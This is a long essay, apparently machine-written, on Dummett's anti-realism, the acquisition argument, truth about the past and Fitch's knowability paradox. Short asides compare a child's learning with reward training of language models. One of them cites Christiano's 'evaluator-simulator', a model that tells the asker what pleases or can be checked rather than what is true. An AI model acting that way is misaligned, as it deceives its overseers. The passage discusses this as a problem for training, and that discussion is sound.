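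Dummett argued that three beliefs cannot all be right: that understanding a sentence is knowing its truth condition, that understanding must show in public abilities, and that truth may go beyond all evidence. Wright admitted that he had no general proof that realists could not hold all three, and instead challenged them to identify an ability that would show knowledge of truth conditions that go beyond all evidence. Miller (2002), in *What is the Manifestation Argument?*, distinguished a strong and a weak version of this challenge. He argued that anti-realists had in effect conceded that realism can meet the strong one. He thought the weak one was unmotivated, and that realists could meet it anyway by building on the work of McDowell and Peter Strawson.

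Shahmir and HosseinKhani also think Wright's remaining demand is unreasonable, because we expect a competent speaker to know how to use a sentence, but not to have a view on whether its truth condition might hold undetectably. If the demand were fair, it would be just as fair to ask anti-realists to show that ordinary speakers understand truth as limited by evidence. Shahmir and HosseinKhani add that Wittgenstein wanted philosophers to clear up misunderstandings about language, not to demand explanations that go beyond what speakers do. This appeal to Wittgenstein would probably not have persuaded Dummett, who accepted that meaning is use but said he had never been able to sympathise with Wittgenstein's view of philosophy.

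The comparison with anti-realism is a stronger objection. If speakers' behaviour doesn't show whether they take truth to go beyond evidence or to be limited by it, then the manifestation requirement counts equally against realism and anti-realism. Dummett's argument would then not count against realism in particular, though this wouldn't be a reason to be a realist.

In *Manifestability and Semantic Realism*, Gamble (2003) replied to Miller from the realist side. She thought his defence failed, and that other realists who accept Dummett's and Wittgenstein's framework for thinking about meaning are likely to fail too. In her view, realists should instead start from realism about the world and explain meaning in terms of causes.

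### Behaviour and justification

Anti-realists argue that understanding must show in behaviour, rather than in the brain, because people use language to communicate and other speakers must be able to see what they mean. Some realists, including Noam Chomsky and John Burgess, suspect this argument of behaviourism, the doctrine that we can reduce claims about minds to claims about outward behaviour. They regard understanding as a mental state that a person's use of language need not fully reveal. If the manifestation requirement demands a behaviourist account of understanding, they reject the requirement and step 5, which depends on it.

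Sanford Shieh defends a different reading of Dummett, in which the manifestation requirement rests on what we can make sense of when we talk about meaning. As Raatikainen summarises it, two speakers who agree about what would justify a statement attach the same meaning to it. Suppose Anna is a realist about Socrates's sneeze, Ben is an anti-realist, and they would accept the same things as evidence for it. On Shieh's reading they mean the same by a statement that he sneezed, so Anna's verification-transcendent truth condition can't be part of what she means. The principle doesn't reduce the mind to behaviour, because judging that a letter supports a claim is itself a mental act. The realist still has to explain what Anna knows that Ben does not.

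The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses psychological experiments against Dummett's claim that understanding shows completely in the abilities people exercise when judging whether sentences are true. Experimenters asked subjects to assess arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; bikes are vehicles; so bikes have wheels" and conflict versions such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels". Both conclusions follow from their premises. Across hundreds of such studies, most university-educated subjects accepted the argument about bikes, rejected the one about boats, and did not mention any logical rule when questioned.

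The psychologist Wim De Neys argued in 2012 that these people still detect that something is wrong. On conflict problems their skin conductance rises, a sign of arousal, and their eyes jump more often to the premises and the conclusion. Activity also increases in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the brain involved in detecting conflicts. They take longer to answer and are less confident. De Neys concluded that they recognise the logical rule, but usually too weakly to overcome a bias against reasoning that leads to an obviously false conclusion.

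If he is right, a person can grasp a rule that her verdicts on particular sentences hide, and this counts against a strict version of steps 5 and 6. Dummett's defenders can reply that other people can observe slow answers and low confidence, and that the same subjects follow the rule when they accept the argument about bikes. Anyone with a little logic can also check whether the argument about boats is valid. The realist has to show that people understand a condition that nobody could check, so the studies do not test what the realist needs.

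### Water in 1750

Raatikainen's own objection, which concerns what speakers have to know, uses a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, an imaginary planet called Twin Earth is just like ours, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two apart. People on both planets would have given the same justification for saying that a glass contained water, since the liquid was clear and tasteless and quenched thirst. Yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If words that refer to different things differ in meaning, the two populations agreed about justification but meant different things, which contradicts the principle that Shieh found in Dummett.

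Putnam used such cases to argue for semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and not only on what she knows. Michael Devitt gave the example of echidnas. He once knew next to nothing about them, but he could still ask questions and make true or false statements about them, because his use of the word was linked to the animals through other speakers. If externalism is right, a person can use a sentence competently without knowing its truth condition in the sense that the manifestation argument requires, and step 2 fails. Raatikainen concludes that a sentence may have a verification-transcendent truth condition that its speakers do not know. The Socrates sentence would then be about a particular man and a familiar kind of event because of how our words are connected to them, whether or not anything in our behaviour shows that we grasp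 its truth condition.

Raatikainen does not try to prove externalism, though he is confident that it is defensible. He notes that Dummett seems to have admitted early on that his view must be wrong if externalism is correct. Wright and Karen Green have held that the two views are compatible, but Raatikainen says he cannot see how. They may be compatible because anti-realists need not restrict themselves to the chemistry of 1750, and a later chemist could tell H₂O from XYZ. Twin Earth shows that meaning can go beyond what speakers count as justification at a given time, which undermines Dummett's picture of what speakers know. It does not show that a truth can go beyond every possible check.

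One can also reject step 2 while keeping the slogan that meaning is use. Vignolo (2010), in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism*, distinguishes two readings of the slogan. The first, which Vignolo attributes to Dummett, explains meaning in terms of truth and is therefore committed to tying truth to evidence. The second keeps meaning and truth separate, so it has no such commitment. Someone who prefers the second reading can agree that understanding is a matter of use and leave open whether truth extends beyond evidence.

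### What would follow if the argument were sound

If the argument succeeds, our understanding of the Socrates sentence does not consist in grasping a condition that either held or did not, whether or not anyone could tell. The realist then loses her reason for insisting that the sentence must be true or false, though it does not follow that it is neither. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an anti-realist who reasons as intuitionists do can say at most that nobody now has a warrant to assert that Socrates either sneezed or did not. This is compatible with there being a fact about whether he did.

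Withholding that assertion affects how people reason. Suppose a mathematician has proved that R follows both from Goldbach's conjecture and from its negation. In classical logic she has proved R, because the conjecture either holds or does not. An intuitionist cannot accept the proof until somebody proves or refutes the conjecture. Wittgenstein had suggested that a realist and an idealist might differ only in their battle cries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett found in such cases a disagreement about which inferences are valid.

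Even so, an anti-realist may be able to keep the statement that Socrates either sneezed or did not. Wright described a way to do this without assuming bivalence. A theory that leaves some questions open can be completed in different ways, each of which allows us to decide every sentence. On Wright's proposal, a sentence is true if it comes out true in all of these completions. "P or not-P" is then always true, because each completion makes one half true, even if neither half is true in all of them. This doesn't require any truths that we would be unable to recognize. Wright only outlined such a case, but he concluded that accepting classical logic does not by itself commit anyone to realism.

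It is harder to stop at the weaker conclusion about Socrates than about Goldbach's conjecture, because an intuitionist would treat a demonstration that the conjecture cannot be proved as a refutation of it. Wright considered extending this rule to ordinary statements, so that we may deny a statement whenever we are justified in thinking that no investigation could justify asserting it. We could then deny that Jones, who never faced danger, was brave, merely because no evidence of his courage could turn up. The rule would also let us say that Socrates did not sneeze. But an anti-realist who rejects the rule needs another way to avoid saying that neither "he sneezed" nor "he did not" is true, since anti-realists hold that truth requires possible evidence, and here there can be none.

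If she counts a friend at the bedside as a possible checker, like the doctor beside Caesar, the manifestation argument gives her no reason to doubt that the sentence is true or false. If she counts only people who could investigate now, the argument applies, but she has to explain why losing evidence should affect what we may say about the past. On that stricter view, a person marking answers about Socrates would have no warrant to assume that one of the two answers, "yes" or "no", is correct, or to mark both wrong.

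## Dummett's acquisition argument

The manifestation argument starts from adults who already understand the sentence about Socrates. Dummett's acquisition argument is about how they could have learned to understand it. He held that nobody could have learned a concept of truth that goes beyond what people can recognise, because nothing in a child's training could have supplied it. The child's position is rather like that of a model whose trainers can reward only the answers they can check.

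### What a child can be shown

Dummett put the argument most clearly in "The Reality of the Past", an essay of 1969. Following the reconstruction that Gardiner (1994), in *Dummett and Putnam*, gives, it runs:

1. People learn their language, so they must have acquired any concept that explains what their sentences mean.
2. A child learns what a sentence means from how other people use it. She has nothing else to go on, because use exhausts meaning.
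3. People use sentences, and correct a child's use of them, in response to situations they can recognise. She learns "it rained" from people who remember the rain or can see the puddles.
4. So the only concept of truth she can form for such a sentence is one on which it is true when some recognisable situation justifies it.
5. A verification-transcendent truth condition could hold when there is no such situation.
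6. So she could not have acquired the concept of such a condition, and it cannot explain what her sentences mean.

Dummett wrote of the realist's conception that "there simply was no means by which we could be shown this". Wright considered two possible means, pointing and description. Parents cannot point to a state of affairs that nobody can detect. They could describe it, but the child's ability to understand that description is what the realist has to explain.

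The argument depends heavily on step 2. If children bring something of their own to learning a language, a limit on what they are shown need not limit what they come to understand. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that children learn to speak using a dedicated part of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Dummett has little common ground with such thinkers. He regarded Chomsky's unconscious rules of grammar as at best a hypothesis, whereas he wanted an orderly account of facts that anyone can observe.

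Someone who accepts step 2 can still doubt step 4, because a concept may cover more than the cases used to teach it. Gardiner's example is the temperature at an exact place and moment inside the sun. Nobody could show this to a child, but the child can learn about temperature, places, times and the sun separately, and then put them together.

### Which argument comes first

Wright thought that the acquisition argument had no force of its own. If it were clear that we understand some statements as realists say we do, how we learned to would be an interesting question but would not matter to the dispute. The anti-realist therefore has to show first that we have no such understanding, which is what the manifestation argument is meant to do.

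Gardiner, who defends realism, agrees that the manifestation argument is prior. Slade (1982) agrees too, though she defends the opposite view in *Anti-Realism*. She thinks Dummett was mistaken to find a separate argument for anti-realism in how people acquire language. Their agreement makes it hard to treat the two arguments as independent evidence. If the manifestation argument fails, the acquisition argument can still leave realists with something awkward to explain, but it cannot show that they are wrong.

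The realist's simplest explanation is the compositionality reply, that children learn the sentence about Socrates by learning its words and how they combine. Gardiner adds that a child who has the concept of a recognisable condition and the concept of "not" can form the concept of an unrecognisable one. An anti-realist will answer that the realist's "not" already assumes the realist's notion of truth, and can add that understanding a phrase doesn't guarantee that anything could fit it. For example, we understand "a whole number larger than every other", though there can be no such number.

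### Sheep and hidden objects

The philosopher Colin McGinn imagined people rooted like trees on the north side of a mountain. They see sheep wander off towards the south side and later come back. They can never see the south side, but to explain what they do see, they will naturally form a theory that it exists and that sheep do things there. McGinn concluded that people can acquire a conception of a reality they are unable to observe, and that only empiricist dogma would lead anyone to deny this.

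Infants do something similar long before they can speak. Psychologists infer what babies expect from how long they look at different displays. In a well-known experiment, four-month-olds watch the two ends of a rod move together behind a block until they lose interest. The experimenters then remove the block and show them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap where the block had been. The babies look longer at the pieces, which seem to surprise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the general finding that infants of this age represent a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever hides it. It counts this as evidence that "verification-transcendent" content is present from the earliest stages of development.

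That claims too much. The experiments count against the view that all content comes from the public use of words, since these infants have no words, and so they weaken step 2. But the middle of the rod is only out of sight. An adult can look behind the block, and the experimenter removes the block a minute later. McGinn's south side is similar, because a visitor could walk round to it. In both cases a learner goes beyond what she can detect for herself, which Dummett would have agreed people do, but neither case involves a condition that nobody could ever detect. An infant's expectation about a rod also falls short of a concept of truth.

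### An odd or an even number of dinosaurs

The word "or" offers a more direct route. People say that a coin will land heads or tails without knowing which, and that one of a million lottery tickets will win without being willing to say that any particular ticket will. "Or" is useful largely because it lets speakers who can't choose between possibilities tell others which ones are open. Somebody will eventually see the coin and the winning ticket, but most people are just as happy to say that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which.

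The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a child could learn the realist's concept of truth from statements whose truth is undetectable. If there were dinosaurs, there was some definite number of them. Every whole number is odd or even, so either "the number was odd" or "the number was even" is true, though nobody could detect which. A child who follows this reasoning, having learned the word "true" from statements about coins and weather, has been shown how a statement can be true though nobody could verify it.

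An anti-realist will object that the opening move already assumes a realist idea, that there was a definite number of long-dead animals whether or not anyone could have counted them. The anti-realist can also object to the step from the whole statement to one of its halves, as Wright did over Jones's courage. These objections bear on whether the child would be *right* to reason like this, but they do not show that she could not learn to, which is what step 6 claims. To keep step 6, the anti-realist must say that the child picks up only a confused habit of speech.

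Learning to accept statements with "or" doesn't teach someone which of them have a hidden answer, though. "The heroine has a brother or a sister" is just as acceptable as the statement about dinosaurs if that is what the novelist wrote, but there is no hidden fact about which she has. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs to know something about dinosaurs and novels, for example that animals exist in definite numbers and that characters have only the properties their authors give them.

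### Truth-value links

A child might also learn about the unreachable past through the present. On Monday she can look out of the window and see that "it is raining" is true. She also knows that if this sentence is true on Monday, then "it rained yesterday" is true on Tuesday. Philosophers call such connections truth-value links, and they hold even if the evidence is lost. A teaching guide, *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, uses Dummett himself as an example. If he is in his college room one day in 1969, then it will be true in 1970 that he was there, even if a bomb falls on Oxford in December 1969 and destroys every trace of his movements.

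Someone who tries to apply the link on Tuesday may seem to reason in a circle, since she must already understand what it was for "it is raining" to be true the day before. The realist's explanation works better if it starts on Monday, while it is raining. The child can then see that Tuesday's past-tense statement will be true whether or not the puddles last.

Dummett's 1969 essay contains an answer to this. His anti-realist accepts the links, because they are basic to our understanding of the past tense. According to a course handout on the essay, *The reality of the past* (2023), she should say that a past-tense statement, whenever it is made, is true if and only if there is evidence for it *now*. She must not say that it is true only if there is evidence for it *at the time it is made*. On Monday she can see the rain, so she says that Tuesday's "it rained yesterday" will be true. If by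 Tuesday every trace has gone and nobody remembers, she no longer calls the statement true. She keeps the link on both days, because she never accepts one of the linked statements while rejecting the other.

The realist will say that the anti-realist has contradicted herself between Monday and Tuesday. But to say so he has to consider both days at once, as if from outside time, and she denies that anyone can do this. Dummett thought that she, not the realist, took time seriously. To stay consistent, she must accept that the truth about Monday's weather changes as the evidence is lost. Slade accepts anti-realism about the past but rejects this treatment of the links.

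Dummett also described someone who is an anti-realist only about the past. She considers every history compatible with what we now know. The teaching guide's example is the two princes who died in the Tower of London, and it supposes that the only suspects are Richard III and Henry, Earl of Richmond. In one history Richard killed them, and in another Henry did. She accepts that Richard either killed them or did not, since that holds in each history, but she accepts neither that he killed them nor that he did not.

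### What Dummett later conceded

On either version, nobody may call a statement about an event true if the event has left no trace. Moretti, in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, describes Dummett as reluctantly endorsing this result in 1969, while Butterfield (2012), in *On Time chez Dummett*, thinks he explored the idea hoping to find grounds to reject it. Dummett later called it "repugnant", because it removed forgotten events from reality and not merely from our knowledge. He tried to avoid it in lectures at Columbia University in 2002, which he published as *Truth and the Past* in 2004.

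Dummett changed the theory because of a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg. The mathematician Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. Suppose an observer stands at each bridge, leaves as soon as he sees a certain walker cross it, and reports later without giving the time. From the reports we know that the walker crossed every bridge, so by Euler's proof he crossed some bridge twice, but nobody can now find out which. Since a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, it is true that he crossed some bridge twice, even though we have no means of observing it. Dummett decided that a statement can be true without our having the means to verify it, as long as someone *could have* verified it, as one of the observers would have done if he had stayed at his post.

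On the new view, a report of something observable is true if and only if an observer in the right place at the right time would have observed it. The observer can be any creature we might communicate with, and may use instruments. So "his heart skipped a beat" may be true of Caesar even though no trace survives, if a doctor taking his pulse would have noticed it. This considerably changes step 4. In Dummett's 1969 account, the learner's concept of truth extended only to situations that justify a statement and that she could recognise. By 2004 he thought that the way we learn to talk about the past supports a concept that extends to observations nobody made.

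Dummett still refused to say that Caesar's heart must either have skipped a beat or not. A doctor with a living patient can say that his heart either is or is not skipping a beat, even if she doesn't check, because she has a way to find out. For Caesar, we would need a definite truth about what a doctor would have felt had one been there. Dummett held that such a claim is good only if something would justify it, and there may be nothing that would. Insisting that there must be something assumes the realist's view that the world is determinate independently of us. So counting a possible doctor as a checker allows truths about Caesar that nobody can now check, but it does not restore bivalence.

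Moretti argues that the past still vanishes. In his example, a man comes home to find his parrot dead, with feathers all over the lounge and in the cat's claws. He is justified in saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill the bird. Then he cleans up, the cat cleans its claws, and everyone forgets. There is no longer any ground for saying what an observer would have seen, so on Dummett's principles there is no longer any ground for counting the killing as part of reality.

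Much depends on whether the ground has to exist now. If it is enough that somebody once had it, then it is still true after the cleaning that the cat was guilty. But Dummett would need to explain how evidence can lapse without affecting truth, which his 1969 position did not allow. Allowing past grounds would also not help with a skipped heartbeat that nobody ever had a reason to suspect. Moretti mentions that an omniscient observer would solve the problem, but doubts that Dummett would want one, since Dummett's theory is about what creatures with our limited powers can justify.

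### The child and the model

Suppose a model takes the child's place, rewards replace the adults' corrections, and the trainers reward only answers to questions they can check. The model is then never given the correct answer to an uncheckable question, just as nobody has ever corrected a child about Socrates's sneeze by checking what happened. The rewards therefore cannot distinguish a model that says "yes" when a thing is so from one that says "yes" when the evaluator could find that it is so. To this extent the comparison is exact, and step 3 describes the model's training better than it describes how most children learn language.

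But developers don't train language models on checkable questions alone. Before the reward training, they train the model on a large body of human writing, and people often write about things nobody can check. They speculate about who killed the princes, say that we will never know, and assume that there is a fact we will never know. The model learns to continue such sentences long before anyone rewards it for a correct answer, so it has had a chance to pick up the pattern of use that expresses people's concept of truth, whatever that concept is. If the anti-realists are right, it will also have picked up our common mistake about truth.

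Children also hear adults talk about the distant past, but an anti-realist will say that this talk is only more use, and that use cannot convey more than people can show. The same objection applies to the written record. A model trained only on text differs from a child in another way, because a child hears "it's raining" while rain is falling, and the model is given only the sentence. The model is trained on far more talk about uncheckable things than any child will hear, but has much less experience of checking.

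A model that had acquired the realist's concept might still not use it when answering. Christiano's evaluator-simulator may understand a question about Alice's thoughts and still say whatever will please the person asking. Dummett claims that training cannot supply the concept, whereas Christiano's claim is about which of two models a reward will favour, and both models may have the concept. So a realist who explains how children learn the concept from "odd or even" has answered Dummett but has not made the honest reporter any easier to train.

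## The argument that some truths cannot be known

Dummett came to allow for hypothetical observers of the past, but he still held that a truth about the past must be something somebody could have found out. The knowability principle extends this idea to all truths: if a statement is true, somebody could know it. Theories that define truth by what an ideal inquiry would accept usually imply the principle too. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time.

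Fitch was trying to define value in terms of what a person would want if she knew certain truths, not to attack anti-realism. Truths she could not know caused trouble for the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains. An anonymous referee had sent him the proof in 1945. Sixty years later Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, established that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church. Philosophers mostly overlooked the result at first. Timothy Williamson, who studied at Oxford from 1973 to 1980, recalls in *Tennant's troubles* that the anti-realists there held that all truths are knowable and never mentioned Fitch's argument.

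### The proof

The proof uses two operators, phrases that turn one statement into another. K stands for "it is known that", and Kp is true if anyone ever knows that p. The symbol ◇ stands for "it is possible that". The knowability principle is p → ◇Kp, for every statement p.

The proof relies on the assumptions that anyone who knows a conjunction (a statement of the form "p and q") knows each part of it, and that whatever somebody knows is true. It also relies on the principles that anything provable by logic alone is necessarily true, and that nothing necessarily false is possible.

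Let O be the statement "the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd", and let U be "O is true and nobody ever knows it". In symbols, U is O ∧ ¬KO, where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and KO means "somebody at some time knows O".

1. Suppose that somebody, at some time, knows U: K(O ∧ ¬KO).
2. She then knows both parts: KO ∧ K¬KO.
3. Whatever she knows is true, so nobody ever knows O: ¬KO.
4. But by step 2 she does know O, so KO ∧ ¬KO, which is a contradiction.
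5. So nobody ever knows U: ¬KU.
6. Step 5 follows from the assumptions about knowledge alone, so it holds in every possible situation. Nobody could know U: ¬◇KU.
7. By the knowability principle, if U is true, somebody could know it: U → ◇KU.
8. So U is not true: ¬(O ∧ ¬KO).
9. So if the number was odd, somebody at some time knows that it was: O → KO.

The same steps apply to every statement, not just the one about dinosaurs. The proof does require K to cover all times. In 2027, a person could learn that the number was odd and that nobody knew it in 2026, but nobody could ever learn that the number was odd and that nobody ever knows it.

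Nobody can say whether U is true, because the number may have been even. In that case the matching statement, "the number was even and nobody ever knows it", would be true unless somebody at some time finds out. Someone who accepts bivalence can therefore be almost certain that one of the two statements is true, even though nobody could know either one. Williamson (1987) states the general result in *On knowledge of the unknowable*: if p is an unknown truth, then it is an unknowable truth that p is an unknown truth.

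Changing the assumptions about knowledge is unlikely to avoid the paradox. Williamson and Mark Jago have found versions of the proof that do not assume that knowing a conjunction means knowing its parts. Replacing "somebody knows" with "somebody rationally believes" also produces similar paradoxes. Most replies therefore change the logic or the principle that every truth can be known.

### Intuitionistic logic

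Intuitionistic logic accepts steps 1 to 8 but not step 9. From step 8 an intuitionist can infer only O → ¬¬KO, meaning that if the number was odd, it is false that nobody ever knows it was odd. The two negations cancel in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, because refuting the claim that nobody knows something does not identify anyone who knows it. In 1982 Williamson argued that Fitch's proof was therefore a reason for anti-realists to adopt intuitionistic logic rather than a refutation of their view.

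The intuitionist must still say that there are no unknown truths. Williamson suggested that she could express our ignorance by saying "not every truth is known". In classical logic, this implies that there is an unknown truth, but in intuitionistic logic it doesn't, so the intuitionist can assert it without contradicting herself.

This is less satisfactory for a particular question, such as whether the number was odd. Step 8 implies that if nobody ever knows that the number was odd, then it was not odd. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows that the number was not odd, then it is false that it was not odd. Suppose, as nearly everyone does, that nobody will ever know either. Then the number was not odd, and it is also false that it was not odd, which is a contradiction. An intuitionist who keeps the knowability principle must therefore deny that nobody will ever find out whether the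 number was odd, though she need not predict that somebody will. Philip Percival published this objection in 1990.

The rule behind this result is harmless in arithmetic, because intuitionists already reason this way about statements that cannot be proved. But it is hard to see why the number of dinosaurs could not be odd just because nobody knows what it is. An anti-realist need not accept the similar rule that Wright considered for Jones's courage, but the knowability principle commits her to this one.

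Some anti-realists accept the consequence. By 2009 Dummett thought that O → ¬¬KO, generalised to all statements, was the best expression of his view. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) goes further and argues that the apparent paradox comes from a classical misreading of the intuitionist's principles. Dummett had argued for intuitionistic logic from his theory of meaning, so it is not an ad hoc response to Fitch. The rewording of our ignorance is harder to defend. Jonathan Kvanvig asked why anyone should prefer it to the ordinary statement that there are truths nobody knows, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy his question remains unanswered.

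### Restricting the principle

Neil Tennant (2002) restricts the knowability principle in *Victor Vanquished*, claiming only that all Cartesian truths are knowable. A statement is Cartesian if no contradiction follows from supposing that somebody knows it. Steps 1 to 4 derive a contradiction from supposing that somebody knows U, so U is not Cartesian and step 7 fails. The restricted principle still implies that if the number was odd, somebody could know that it was.

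Michael Hand and Kvanvig objected that Tennant's only reason for the restriction was that it avoids the paradox. Tennant replied that restrictions of this kind are normal when philosophers clarify a concept, and that his version better captures what realists and anti-realists disagree about. Both sides can agree that nobody could know U. They disagree about whether a statement like O could be true without anyone being able to know it, and an argument about U does not settle that. This is a good reason to discuss the restricted principle, but not to believe it. An anti-realist who believed it because she thought that truth just is what someone could recognise would have to explain why U is an exception.

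Williamson tried to show that the paradox returns even with the restriction. Suppose that there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot, that nobody ever knows it, and that there are 13 books on his desk. His example is the statement "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, 13 is even". The second part is true in classical logic because its "if" clause is false. If the statement is Cartesian, somebody could know it. But anyone who knew it would know about the pottery, which would make the "if" clause true, and 13 would be even. Tennant answered that the statement is not Cartesian, because knowing it implies something necessarily false. This reply treats "13 is even" as a contradiction and makes the scope of the principle depend on how many books are on a desk.

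Dummett's restriction, published in 2001, is stricter. He imagined an anti-realist called Victor who applies the knowability principle only to basic statements and defines the truth of other statements in terms of their parts. For example, "p and q" is true when p is true and q is true. If we count O as basic, U is true when somebody could have known that the number was odd and nobody ever does. According to Dummett, this was "precisely the type of situation he wished to envisage".

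Building up truth from simple statements is a standard method in logic, so Dummett's restriction has some independent basis. But Tennant objected that it concedes too much to classical mathematicians. Basic statements of arithmetic, such as "7 + 5 = 12", can all be checked by calculation, so a classical mathematician can agree that the true ones are knowable and still insist that Goldbach's conjecture, which is not basic, must be either true or false. Victor can no longer object that such a truth might be unknowable, because his principle now covers only basic statements. Tennant also found no reason in Dummett for excluding complex statements that somebody plainly could know.

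*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (Fan, 2026) tries to explain why U should be excluded. It keeps the principle for every proposition, but counts something as a proposition only if it is "graspable", meaning that a person could coherently treat it as a candidate for knowledge. The conjunction of two graspable propositions need not be graspable. Fan constructs a model with three situations, which can be applied to our example. In the first, the number is odd and nobody knows it. In the second, somebody knows that it is odd. In the third, it is even and somebody knows that nobody ever knows it to be odd. Each part of U is therefore knowable from the first situation, but in no situation does anybody know both. The model shows that the restricted principle does not imply that every truth is known.

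Fan excludes U because knowing it would be self-defeating, a reason close to Tennant's test. Fan also allows that people can understand U and even believe it. Lost facts are a more serious difficulty for Fan's account. One of Fan's own examples of a graspable proposition that nobody can know is about a past event that left no recoverable trace. If such a proposition is true, it is a counterexample to the knowability principle, which covers all graspable propositions.

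Brogaard and Salerno argued against the restrictions without using U. They assumed that the principle also works in reverse, so that whatever can be known is true, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. If the number was odd, somebody could know that it was, and so could know that somebody knows it. By the reverse principle, somebody does know that the number was odd. The argument applies the principle only to O and "somebody knows O", which are both Cartesian, though Dummett might not count the second as basic.

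The reverse principle, that whatever can be known is true, is the weak point. Schlöder (2019) notes in *Counterfactual knowability revisited* that grass could have been purple and somebody could have known it, but grass is not purple. The principle holds only if "can be known" means that somebody could know how things are in *our* situation. Dorothy Edgington's reply to Fitch is based on this idea.

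### Knowing our situation from another

In 1985 Edgington distinguished the situation a person is in from the situation her knowledge is about. Someone whose tooth is still in place can know that she would be in pain if a dentist pulled it out, and somebody in a different possible situation might likewise know something about ours. Edgington therefore revised the principle to say that if p is actually true, it is possible for somebody to know that p is actually true. Nobody in our situation can know U, but a person who had counted the dinosaurs might know that, in the situation where nobody counted them, the number was odd and nobody ever knew it. There is no contradiction, because she is not one of the people whose ignorance she describes.

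Schlöder gives the example of eating a bowl of muesli without counting the oats. He ate some definite number that nobody will ever know, but he could have counted them. Edgington's own example is a disintegrating comet that scientists have one chance to analyse. If their probe lands safely, they learn what the comet is made of. They can then also know that if the probe had broken, the comet would have had the same composition and nobody would ever have found out.

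Williamson objected that a person in another situation cannot single out ours. If she says "the actual situation", she means her own. She could describe ours, but a description complete enough to pick it out would include the fact that the number of dinosaurs was odd. She would then know only the triviality that the number was odd in a situation where it was odd. Edgington (2010) argued in *Possible knowledge of unknown truth* that non-trivial knowledge is possible, because two situations can share a history up to some event. The scientists can then refer to ours as the one where the landing went wrong. Schlöder answered that this works when there is only one other outcome. If the event is a roll of two dice, which has 36 outcomes, the person in the other situation has to describe the outcome she means, and Williamson's objection applies again.

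Schlöder proposed considering only possible situations that differ from ours because somebody successfully carried out an inquiry. Someone who counts the oats can know that there would have been the same number if he had not. This works less well for dinosaurs. Keeping count of every dinosaur for more than 160 million years would almost certainly disturb some of them, and one trampled egg could change an odd total to an even one. The counter would know the number in her own situation, but not whether it would have been odd without her. We could imagine an observer who disturbs nothing, but the principle would then depend on a being very unlike any investigator.

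Of the replies that revise the knowability principle, Edgington's is the least motivated by the wish to avoid Fitch's conclusion, since people often know things about situations other than their own. It is also the only one on which somebody could know U. But its defenders have to explain how someone in another situation could know about ours, which is difficult even in the dinosaur example.

### Lost facts

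Fitch's proof shows that nobody could know U, because of its form. It does not show that nobody could know whether Socrates sneezed, or whether the number of dinosaurs was odd. Likewise, nobody could know that "there were 412 oats in the bowl and nobody ever knows it", although anyone at the table could have counted the oats. Tennant calls this structural unknowability and contrasts it with the kind realists care about, where nobody could find out about the subject itself. An anti-realist can accept the proof and still think that a friend at the bedside could have heard Socrates sneeze.

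The proof does weaken the manifestation argument, a general argument for anti-realism. If understanding a statement required an ability to recognise its truth, as that argument suggests, we would not understand U, because nobody could recognise that it is true. But we do understand it. The anti-realist can reply that we understand U through its parts, each of which somebody could recognise as true. That is a form of the compositionality reply, which realists use for the sentence about Socrates, so the anti-realist has to explain why it works for "and" but not for the past tense.

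### "What could come to be known" as a target

Suppose that developers count a model's answer as correct if somebody could come to know it. They ask the model whether this sentence is true: "The number of dinosaurs was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was." The model could never be correct in saying "yes", because anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false. If the number was odd and nobody ever finds out, "yes" is true and "no" is false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so neither answer meets the developers' standard.

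Few people will ask that question, but a maintenance model might be asked about a crack in a particular seal. "This seal is cracked and nobody will ever know it" has the same form as U, and if the model convinced an engineer with good evidence, the statement would become false. This problem does not arise for the target with "nobody will ever find out whether the number of dinosaurs was odd or even". Somebody can know that this statement is true, because it does not specify whether the number was odd or even.

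To mark a plain "odd" or "even", the developers have to decide who counts as somebody who could come to know, which Fitch's proof does not settle. If only people who can still investigate count, neither answer is correct. If a possible observer in the age of the dinosaurs counts too, one of them may be. But the developers cannot treat the target as equivalent to truth unless they adopt one of the replies above. In classical logic, if somebody could come to know every true answer, then each true answer is in fact known by somebody at some time.

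## Truth as what an ideal evaluator would accept

Developers could describe a better judge than any they have, instead of asking what somebody could come to know. A correct answer would be one that this judge would accept, even if nobody is ever in the judge's position. Philosophers call such accounts epistemic theories of truth, because they explain truth in terms of evidence and justification. The best-known versions come from the Americans Charles Sanders Peirce and Hilary Putnam, and from Wright. A developer who read them as specifications would want to know who judges, what evidence the judge has, and how each theory treats a fact like Socrates's sneeze, which left no trace.

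### Peirce and the end of inquiry

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce (1878) defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen. In his example, investigators measure the speed of light in different ways, such as timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons or using the methods of the physicists Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they move closer together as each investigator improves his method.

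Peirce admitted that all humans might accept some arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts. Even then, the true opinion would be the one a later species would reach if it investigated for long enough. By this definition, approval from every living evaluator would not make an answer true.

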